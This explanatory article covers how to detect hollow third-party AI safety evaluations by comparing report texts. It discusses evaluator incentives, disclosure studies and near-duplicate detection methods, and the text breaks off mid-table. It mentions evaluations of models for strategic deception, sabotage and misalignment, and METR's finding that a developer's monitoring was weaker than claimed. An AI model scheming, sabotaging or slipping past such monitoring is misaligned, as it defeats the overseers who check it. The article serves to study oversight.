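# Detecting hollow third-party AI safety evaluations by comparing the text of reports

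## What a hollow evaluation is and what its text can show

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests or reviews an AI model or the developer's safety claims about it. Evaluators look for weak safeguards and for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The public learns of the findings from the evaluators' reports or from system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. In a typical case listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, the organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, and its findings appeared in a system card in July 2026.

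Readers of an evaluation report can rarely check that the tests took place. An evaluator could in principle change some details in a prepared text and publish it as the outcome of testing. Reports produced this way might share wording, mistakes or a writing style, and someone who compared many reports might notice.

Developers commission most of the evaluations that involve non-public information. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception to voluntary participation, since developers who sign it must obtain outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time specialists, at non-profits such as METR and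 Apollo Research and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, so they have inside knowledge of the field and a stake in its growth.

The money comes from charities and from the developers. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and that some decline it. METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free model access. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment for a six-week project inside the company, but that OpenAI covers the computing costs.

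Developers also influence what assessors publish. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Transluce keeps editorial control over the report on its pilot, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Investors, insurers, policymakers and businesses choosing a model all have reason to read the results of third-party evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that study AI evaluation, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues liken a system card to a company's financial statements, because the company prepares both itself and outsiders want someone independent to check them.

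### Four cases, three of them hollow

A hollow evaluation is a report that presents conclusions as the result of testing that the evaluator did not do, or that was too thin to support them. In the clearest case, the evaluator does no testing and republishes an earlier report with a new model name and date and a few adjusted scores.

Testing that did take place can also be too thin to support the evaluation's conclusion. Suppose an evaluator sends fifty questions to a model in an afternoon and concludes that the model could never help a novice make a pathogen. The answers are real, but they can't support that conclusion. Thinness is a matter of degree, and even honest AI evaluation is thin by the standards of other industries. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months.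 A short test is sound if the evaluator discloses how short it was and limits the conclusion to what the test can support.

In a third kind of hollow report, the evaluator drafts a finding of low risk before running the tests and keeps it whatever the results. Writing the method section and setting the pass mark in advance is good practice, but deciding the conclusion in advance makes the evaluation hollow. Such an evaluator may hold a full set of working papers (the logs, transcripts and notes that record what was done), and only the dates on the drafts would reveal that the conclusion was written first.

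An evaluator may also run every test properly and write up the work in standard wording, and that report is sound however closely it matches the last one. Much of the shared text will be boilerplate, the legal notices and method descriptions that honest reports have in common. Published standards also lead to shared text. For example, Transluce plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence that comes with a checklist. Any two evaluators who complete the checklist will reproduce its questions, even if neither has seen the other's draft.

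Some third-party evaluations involve no testing by design. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates "fact generation", which includes running tests on a model, from "evidence analysis", which means judging facts that somebody else produced. METR (2026) did evidence analysis when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it described its review process in an appendix. Such a review would be hollow only if the reviewers had not done the reading and checking they described. An investigator therefore has to establish what work an evaluator claimed to do before asking whether any of it is missing.

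### Why an evaluator might cut corners

Payment is the most familiar pressure. When auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping", through conscious or unconscious bias towards the client. They cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed. OpenAI says that it never makes payment to an assessor depend on the results, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would make that a rule for every developer. Such a rule removes the crudest incentive, but the developer can still choose a different evaluator next time.

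Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between investors in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support, and doubts that passing the money through a non-profit removes the investors' influence. The argument is about structure and public trust, and includes no evidence that any evaluator skipped a test.

Deadlines can put pressure even on an evaluator who has no wish to please anyone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Much can go wrong in that time. Brundage and colleagues mention software faults that emerge only after hours of testing, tight limits on the number of queries, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. An evaluator who loses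 two of five days this way can report a smaller test or write as though the planned test had gone ahead. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to obtain audits could raise demand so fast that auditors "churn out" poor ones.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, and without it they have little to evaluate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work showing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even when nobody censors them. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on AI evaluators. Newer arrangements let evaluators see more, but evaluators still depend on the developer. Transluce can ask for further access during its pilot, for example, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish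 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the limits of its access.

Evaluators' past and prospective jobs with the developer also matter. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, which misses a pending job offer or a job that ended last month.

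Having a motive to mislead is weak evidence that an evaluator has done so. Evaluators have published findings that were awkward for developers, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed one recent report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The pressures above are also more likely to lead an evaluator to soften a finding than to invent a test. If an evaluator deleted one damaging paragraph from a genuine report, a comparison of texts would miss it because the deletion leaves no copied passage.

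### From similar text to missing tests

An investigator who finds matching text in two reports has to make two inferences to conclude that an evaluation is hollow. The first is that the text has a common source, either because one author copied the other or because both worked from the same document. The second is that, given the common source, tests are missing.

Text is good evidence for a common source. Two people who describe the same procedure independently will share technical terms and short phrases, but they will seldom write the same five sentences in the same order. The investigator can also check this inference against data by assembling a reference set of reports known to rest on real testing, measuring how similar those reports normally are, and seeing whether the suspect pair is unusually similar.

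The inference from a common source to missing tests is much weaker, because a common source has many innocent explanations. An evaluator may reuse its own method section. Two evaluators may both quote the developer's description of the model, or follow the same published protocol. Even if one evaluator copied another's report, the earlier report may rest on months of work, and the evaluator that copied it may have run the tests and reused the text to save effort.

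Missing detail does not prove that an evaluation is hollow, since confidentiality produces the same gaps. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusion relies on facts the report leaves out. An evaluator could publish the same sentence saying that private evidence looked satisfactory after studying that evidence for weeks or without ever opening it. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the working papers or the developer's record of the evaluator's queries.

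The lack of a near-duplicate also doesn't rule out a hollow evaluation, because someone can invent results and describe them in fresh prose.

Honest reports often describe how a test works in the same words. They are much less likely to contain the same results, such as an identical transcript from two different models or the same twelve scores to the first decimal place. Results should vary with the model and the occasion, so a copied result is a direct reason to doubt that the second test took place.

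### How much a match is worth

Four statistical terms make these judgements more exact. The numbers in the examples are invented.

The false-positive rate is the share of sound reports that a method wrongly flags. If a method flags 6 out of 200 sound reports, the rate is 3%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are hollow. If a regulator investigates 20 flagged reports and finds that 5 are hollow, precision is 25%. People easily confuse the two, but a method can have a low false-positive rate and still have poor precision if hollow reports are scarce. The base rate is the share of all reports that are hollow before any screening. If 10 out of 500 reports are hollow, the base rate is 2%. Nobody knows the base rate for AI evaluation reports.

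A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose the same misspelt name appears in both reports in 40% of pairs with a common source and in 1% of pairs written separately. Finding the misspelling in both reports of a new pair then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of a common source.

By the same measure, a common source is only weak evidence of missing tests. If 90% of hollow reports share a source with some other report, and 60% of sound reports do too because honest evaluators also use templates, then finding a common source multiplies the odds that a report is hollow by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

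A better detector hardly helps. Imagine one that flags 95% of reports with a common source and 1% of reports without. The chance of a flag is:

- for a hollow report, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.856;
- for a sound report, 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.574.

The ratio between them is about 1.49. Even a perfect detector of common sources would reach only 1.5. When similar text is evidence about the testing only because it points to a common source, an investigator cannot exceed this limit by measuring similarity more precisely.

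An investigator can get stronger evidence by counting a narrower kind of match, such as repeated test results. If 30% of hollow reports repeat another report's test results but only 0.5% of sound reports do, a repeated result has a likelihood ratio of 60. However, the investigator then misses the 70% of hollow reports with altered numbers.

Investigators have three main methods for examining the text itself. Near-duplicate detection measures how much wording two documents share and flags pairs that score above a stated threshold. Shared-error analysis looks for the same mistake in two or more documents, on the reasoning that independent authors seldom make the same one. Stylometry uses statistics on writing habits, such as the frequency of common words, to judge who wrote a text. No published study appears to have applied these methods to AI evaluation reports, so the evidence on how often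 they go wrong comes from other fields.

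## What AI evaluation reports contain and why they resemble each other

Several research groups have read large numbers of AI evaluation reports to see what they include, and their counts show how much text an investigator would have to compare. Other researchers have studied related documents, such as the model cards of open models and bias audits of hiring software. Those studies help explain how similar documents become when their writers share a template or a legal checklist.

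### How much detail the reports give

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The cards were among the most detailed of their time and covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the card met each criterion. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

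Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one card, but the accounts of individual tests met far fewer. No test in the Gemini card met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and none in the Claude card met more than 11 of 23. None of the three developers printed an example question, explained in full how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. An author who had run no test would struggle to write the last two convincingly, so an investigator loses some of the most useful passages when evaluators omit them.

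All three developers used versions of the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to solve problems in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Three cards are a small sample, but they suggest that organisations don't describe a test in the same way just because they all ran it.

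Matching results can be genuine. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test from SecureBio. OpenAI used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran a harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form probably could no longer distinguish the two models. One repeated score is therefore only weak evidence of a hollow evaluation, much weaker than a long run of them.

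*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and 2025. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine topics, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process, which includes how the developer chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports specified resources such as model access, computing power or time, although readers need those details to recognise a thin evaluation.

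The British and American government institutes wrote two of the 20 reports, after testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1 in late 2024. Staufer and colleagues scored the two reports identically on all nine criteria. The most likely reason is that the institutes used the same format for both.

These scores measure disclosure, not how well the evaluators did the work, so a hollow evaluation could score as well as a sound one. A report could earn full marks on review, for example, by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying why. Staufer and colleagues accept that readers would still have trouble verifying what evaluators disclose.

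A larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It scored 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 183 sources that appeared afterwards, most of them from third parties. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. Part of that gap probably comes from the study's design, because a developer's report scored zero on every subject it skipped, while the researchers searched for third-party studies subject by subject. They excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute from these figures because those reports mostly concern other risks.

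Vague text is too common, and has too many causes, to identify a hollow evaluation. On the scale, a report scored 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", and 2 for a concrete result without enough method or context. A hollow report could easily consist of sentences that score 1, but many passages that developers publish about their own models also score 1. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models and only vague mentions for its latest release in the study. Interviewees attributed such gaps to commercial priorities, political caution and a lack of good tests.

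Brundage and colleagues describe reporting of third-party work on dangerous abilities as sparse and inconsistent, with templates, content and style that vary by evaluator, by developer and from one audit to the next. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors. Confidentiality explains some of these omissions but, according to Brundage and colleagues, far from all of them. This anonymity makes text comparison harder, because an investigator who doesn't know which reports share an evaluator can't tell whether two similar passages come from one organisation reusing its own words.

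Published test results are just as incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 of them for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the source omitted at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for chance variation, and evaluators often use different settings. Still, honest evaluators who test the same model evidently often get different scores, so if two evaluators reported many identical scores, their reports would deserve a closer look.

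### Templates and generated text in model cards

Developers who share their models openly usually describe them in short model cards. Developers write these cards themselves, but there are enough of them to show how templates and software affect text. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. About two-thirds had a card, and the median card was 238 words long.

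Many of these models are derivatives, adapted from existing models. About 30% of derivatives had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and on average their cards were half as long as those of the models they came from. The phrase appeared only with certain kinds of adaptation, so the authors suspect that common software packages insert it. Their count misses generated text from which somebody deleted the phrase, and a generated card may still report real results.

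Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' metadata, the structured labels for attributes such as licence and language. Two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers tend to make the same changes when they adapt a model. Similarly, if two evaluators adapt the same template for similar purposes, their reports may resemble each other more than they resemble the template, even if neither evaluator has seen the other's work.

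Templates can also give documents identical text before anyone fills them in. According to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), the designers of Hugging Face's dataset card template put "More Information Needed" in its sections to encourage authors to complete them. Two cards that share this phrase are openly marked as unfinished.

Language models can now fill in the sections. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to write cards for 48 Hugging Face models from the files stored with them. More than half of the cards were fully correct, and most errors in the others were minor. A second tool rearranged existing cards under standard headings with little loss of information. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), cards written with the now dated GPT-3.5 already scored higher than human-written ones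 for completeness, objectivity and clarity.

These tools draw on existing documents and run no new tests on the model, so a complete, accurate and well-organised report is poor evidence that its author tested anything. Machine-written prose is not evidence that the author skipped testing, because an evaluator could test a model for weeks and then use such a tool to write up the notes.

### Bias audits under New York's hiring law

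New York City's Local Law 144 has produced a public collection of reports by outside auditors of AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary. These audits are narrower than a safety evaluation of a general-purpose model, but they show how reports turn out when a law fixes much of their content.

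The law prescribes the main calculation. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratios are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, though the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

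Some of these numbers will match in any two audits. The most-selected group always has a ratio of 1. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median, and about half of all applicants always do. An investigator has to exclude the numbers fixed by a formula before counting matches between reports.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every such report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Finding and processing them took hundreds of hours. The city seemed to keep no public collection, and the reports came as ordinary documents, slide presentations and web pages. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.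 In such cases, nobody could compare an auditor's successive reports unless someone had archived the earlier ones.

The team mainly criticized the audits as incomplete evaluations of bias. Demographic data were often missing, auditors pooled data in unclear ways, and some made questionable use of "test data", meaning data other than records of real applicants. Readers can spot some of these weaknesses without comparing reports.

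For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 13 unique reports in that study, so several employers had apparently posted the same one. There may be an innocent explanation, such as employers using the same supplier's tool and relying on a single audit of it. A program that looked for duplicates would correctly flag these reports, but readers would learn nothing about the testing from the match.

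The results in those 13 reports were also very similar, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Fair tools would produce that pattern, but so would employers deciding that the law didn't cover their tools with worse results, which the law gives them considerable room to do. The calculation also raises the share of high ratios, because the most-selected group always scores 1. An investigator can't tell from uniformly good results which of these explanations is right.

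Checking a report against outside facts can be more informative than checking it against another report. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) noticed that the mix of racial groups in some published audits made it doubtful that the data came from New York. The law didn't require local data, so the auditors may not have broken any rule. Both authors work for Eticas.ai, which sells software that automates these audits at a fraction of the cost of manual audits. Such software is another reason sound reports look alike, because the same program can process each client's data and present it in the same layout.

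### Two METR reviews side by side

One evaluator's documents can match closely even when the work behind them is different, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Both times, METR wrote an original review and then a second one that took account of expected changes.

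Each web post describes those changes in three consecutive sentences. The March passage is 79 words long, and 68 of those words appear in the same order in the May passage. The sentence about an appendix on the review process is identical in both. In another sentence, METR changed only "second review" to "updated review" and "an updated review" to "a further updated review".

| Passage | March 2026 post | May 2026 post |
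|---|---|---|
| Document under review | Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated-research section of the February 2026 risk report |
| Material from Anthropic | Unredacted report and other material | Additional non-public material |
| Plan if the public version changes | METR will publish an updated review | Almost the same wording |
| Appendix on the review process | One 19-word sentence | The same sentence |

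The matching sentences explain how METR handles revised documents. They contain no information about Claude, and METR had no reason to rewrite them. The reports differ in the document under review, the claim Anthropic made in it and the material METR received. Anyone who compared only the matching sentences would see what looks like a template with the names changed.

The full reviews of the sabotage report are even more alike. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a second METR review with the same title and two-part structure covers the version of 3 March. Both say, in the same words, that the evidence is "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would improve the report in some places. The repeated judgement is unsurprising because METR was assessing two drafts of one document, written about three weeks apart.

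METR's wording has changed over time. The first sentence of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduces "an external review from METR", and by 2026 this had become "METR's external review". The earlier review also opens with Anthropic's argument about two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A few documents can't establish a general pattern, but it makes sense to compare a suspect report with others the evaluator wrote at about the same time, when its standard phrases were probably the same.

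### Signs of real work

Some passages are hard to write without having done the evaluation, such as descriptions of failed runs, odd results, disagreements with the developer, and shortcomings the evaluators found in their methods. An author who is inventing an evaluation has little reason to include these details, since each one gives readers something to question.

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's latest risk report has several of these signs. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that the report's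 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a particularly good sign of real work, because a reviewer who had read only the public report would have had no basis for that conclusion, and Anthropic knows which examples it supplied. Because METR examined evidence that Anthropic had gathered, its review is a better model of how to report disagreement and limits than of how to report failed runs.

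Evaluators who run their own tests run into many mishaps they can record. For example, Brundage and colleagues mention that a developer's overloaded servers may switch to a weaker version of the model without notice. If an evaluator writes down when this happened and which results it affected, the developer can check the account against its own records. Changes to standard tests are also useful details. OpenAI explained in the o3 system card, for instance, that it had made a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols open-ended.

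These signs help only when they are specific. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of their 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but usually in general terms. "Testing time was limited" would fit almost any report, whereas "We lost the second day to a server fault and dropped 40 of the 120 planned tasks" (an invented example) gives facts that somebody can check. A dishonest author could make up that sentence, perhaps with a language model's help, so a regulator would still need the working papers to confirm it.

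A report without such signs may still be sound, because the tests may have gone smoothly or confidentiality may have kept awkward details out.

### Uniform formats and the passages worth comparing

People who write reporting standards want evaluation reports to look alike, which is a serious objection to using similarity as a warning sign. STREAM comes as a checklist, Staufer and colleagues offer a template with a fixed set of topics, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) says it expects evaluators to use report templates more and more, and points to one from the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation.

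An evaluator who followed this advice carefully would publish reports with the same headings, definitions and order every time, so the similarity would show compliance. If a regulator treated it as suspicious, it would investigate the most diligent evaluators most often, and everyone would learn to reword standard passages just to avoid suspicion. Readers would then lose the main benefit of a standard, which is being able to compare reports.

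It is best to compare only the passages in which the evaluator has to judge the particular model. The STREAM criteria offer a rough way to identify them. The number of questions in a test, their format and the scoring method are fixed by the test, so reports that use the same test can properly describe them in the same words. The model version, the safeguards active during testing, the prompting methods, the scores and the reasons for the conclusion are specific to each evaluation. Suppose that two reports on models from different developers gave the same three reasons, in the same words, for thinking the model couldn't help an amateur make a pathogen. A shared template would explain why those paragraphs had the same heading, but not why they gave the same reasons.

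Standard formats make reports easier for investigators to compare because they put corresponding passages under the same headings. Gerchick and colleagues had to write software, and sometimes copy tables by hand, before they could compare the New York audits. They recommend that future laws provide for standard formats and central collections.

However, evaluators often leave out the passages this reply depends on. None of the three cards in the STREAM comparison fully explained how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and few of the reports in the audit-cards study described the evaluators' resources. Once an investigator has set aside the boilerplate, even a long report may have only a page or two left to compare. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming. A dishonest evaluator who knew which passages mattered could write new text for those and copy the rest.

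Evaluators can also repeat a judgement honestly, as METR did in its two reviews of the sabotage report. An investigator therefore needs to check how much the model or document under evaluation changed between the two reports. An evaluator would be expected to reach the same conclusion about two drafts three weeks apart, but the same detailed reasoning about two unrelated models is much harder to explain without copying and would justify a request for the working papers.

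## Measuring copied wording: methods and tested error rates

Once investigators have chosen passages to compare, they need to measure how much wording the passages share. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* describes the usual approach, which is to break each text into a set of short pieces and look for sets that overlap heavily. People who build language models already use this approach to remove repeated pages from their training data, in collections far larger than any archive of evaluation reports.

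### From text to a score

The text needs cleaning first, because a program counts every difference between two strings of characters. *CMASS* (2026), which searched a large collection of web text for repeated documents, put two sets of pages into separate groups because their text differed by a single whitespace character, though it would look identical to a reader. PDF reports introduce other errors, such as words split across lines and page headers mid-sentence. A cleaning program rejoins the words, deletes the headers and page numbers, and puts everything in lower case. Investigators should also keep an untouched copy, because misspellings can be evidence.

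Someone who reuses a template will change the model's name and the scores, so it makes sense to compare the reports twice. For the first comparison, the investigator replaces every name and number with a placeholder, so two copies of the template will match completely. The second comparison keeps the names and numbers, and any text that still matches may include the results.

The program then cuts the text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. The seven-word sentence "the model refused every request for help" has three five-word shingles: "the model refused every request", "model refused every request for" and "refused every request for help". A text of n words has n − k + 1 shingles of k words, and the program keeps one copy of each distinct shingle.

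Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, warn that short shingles make unrelated documents look alike and long ones make similar documents look different. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, used seven-word shingles. One six-word phrase, "this paper is organized as follows", occurs in tens of thousands of the papers they studied.

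The standard score is Jaccard similarity:

J = shared shingles / all distinct shingles in the two texts

Jaccard similarity (J) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. If two reports each have 1,000 distinct shingles and share 900 of them, together they contain 1,000 + 1,000 − 900 = 1,100 distinct shingles, so J = 900 / 1,100 ≈ 0.82. Many programs would classify them as near-duplicates, since 0.8 is a common threshold.

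Now suppose that 850 of the shared shingles come from legal notices and method descriptions that a reporting standard requires. Without them, each report has 150 shingles and the two share 50. The number of distinct shingles is 150 + 150 − 50 = 250, so J = 50 / 250 = 0.20. Excluding boilerplate therefore changes the result from near-duplicates to mostly different. The remaining 50 shingles could still matter. If each is five words long and they all come from one continuous passage, that passage is 54 words long, and someone should read it.

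Jaccard similarity (J) also falls when the two texts differ in length. If a system card reprints a 100-shingle summary from an evaluator's 1,000-shingle report, J is only 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, even though the whole summary is copied. In such cases it is better to divide the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text, which gives 100 / 100 = 1.

### Searching a large collection

A collection of 500 reports contains 124,750 pairs, and an ordinary computer can calculate J exactly for all of them. Shortcuts become useful when an investigator compares every section of every report or searches the web for a passage's source.

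One shortcut, MinHash, replaces each report's shingles with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an arbitrary but fixed number, and the program records the smallest number in each report. The shingle with the smallest number overall is equally likely to be any of the distinct shingles in the two reports. The two recorded numbers match exactly when both reports contain that shingle, so the probability of a match is J, the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct ones. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the proportion of matches to estimate J.

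The estimate has a standard error of √(J(1 − J) / m), where m is the number of hash functions, so halving the error takes four times as many functions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, used 64 functions, giving a standard error of about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

MinHash still leaves a great many pairs of lists to compare, so programs usually add a step called banding. They divide each list into b bands of r numbers and compare two documents only if at least one whole band matches. If the true similarity is s, one band matches with probability s^r. The probability that no band matches is (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance that the program compares the pair is:

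1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the program compares 99.96% of pairs at s = 0.8, about 47% at s = 0.5 and about 5% at s = 0.3. It would almost certainly compare the two reports in the worked example at s = 0.82, but would have only a 0.6% chance of comparing them at s = 0.20.

The settings therefore determine what an investigator can miss. *CMASS* used 73 bands of 7, which catches 99.8% of pairs at a similarity of 0.7. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which prepared training text in many languages, used 14 bands of 8 with a threshold of 0.8. The formula implies that this setting misses about 8% of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8. Missing a duplicate does little harm when preparing training data, but an investigator might miss the pair they were looking for.

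Careful users then calculate the exact J for each pair that banding selects. *SomaliWeb v1* and *CMASS* did this, as did *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes how the developers of an open language model filtered billions of documents. This check removes estimation errors but not matches caused by boilerplate. In *CMASS*, the largest groups of identical documents were mostly website boilerplate and pages where the software had failed to extract the content. The largest group was an empty template from a research portal.

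SimHash, which the computer scientist Moses Charikar devised, turns a whole document into one short fingerprint. Each word has a weight, which is usually higher for rarer words, and a hash made of ones and zeros. For every 1 in the hash the program adds the word's weight to a running total for that position, and for every 0 it subtracts the weight. At the end, positive totals become 1 and the others become 0. Real fingerprints often have 64 positions, but an invented example with four shows the arithmetic:

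| Word | Weight | Hash | Change to the four totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | 4 | 1010 | +4, −4, +4, −4 |
| refused | 2 | 0110 | −2, +2, +2, −2 |
| prompts | 1 | 1001 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Total | | | +3, −3, +5, −5 |

The fingerprint is 1010. If another report has "queries" (hash 0110) instead of "prompts", the totals become +1, −1, +7 and −7, and the fingerprint stays the same. Similar documents therefore have fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. When the program hashes single words, their order makes no difference, so SimHash can't distinguish a copied paragraph from a different paragraph with the same vocabulary.

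### Similar meaning and copied passages

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by the angle between them, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Embeddings can match passages that share few shingles. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* on 27,210 historical news-agency documents containing 122,876 duplicate pairs. Neural methods clearly outperformed hashing and counts of shared word sequences on these noisy texts.

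However, two honest reports on the same test of the same model will also be close in meaning. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using a benchmark of 1,000 texts with a copied passage and 1,000 without for each of three collections (Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and web pages). Each text in the first group contains about half a page copied from a document, with small edits, and surrounded by unrelated text. Each text in the second group is a whole document, shuffled and paraphrased until it shares no passage longer than a sentence or two with the original.

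The researchers measured how often a method scored a text with copying higher than one without, so guessing would give a result of 0.5. Embeddings, tested only on Wikipedia, got 0.000. They ranked the paraphrased documents above those with copied passages every time, because the paraphrases kept the subject of the original while the copied half-pages sat among unrelated material. MinHash got 0.36 on Wikipedia, 0.28 on scientific papers and 0.69 on web pages.

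Olsen and colleagues' own method scored 0.999 on all three. It records where each matching shingle occurs and looks for chains of matches in the same order and similar spacing. If shingles at words 200, 210 and 220 of one report match those at words 950, 960 and 970 of another, the gap is 750 each time, which suggests a copied passage. Stock phrases scattered through two reports would have gaps of different sizes.

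That near-perfect score would probably not carry over to evaluation reports. The same researchers designed the method and the benchmark, and the only boilerplate in the texts without copying was short, such as page headers. Two sound evaluation reports may share half a page of method description, which would form a perfect chain. The benchmark also counted paraphrased documents as not copied, but an investigator might want to find them. Chain matching is still useful because it shows the investigator the matching passage, and they can then judge whether it is boilerplate.

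### Error rates on real documents

The most informative test for this purpose is in Henzinger's *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (2006), which ran a form of shingling and a form of SimHash on 1.6 billion web pages that Google had collected. A person then judged a random sample of nearly 1,900 flagged pairs for each method. A pair counted as correct if the pages differed only in trivial details, such as a timestamp or web address, and as wrong if the main item differed, as with two shop pages for different products.

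The table gives the precision of each method, with undecided pairs counted as not correct.

| Method | All pairs | Same site | Different sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingling | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
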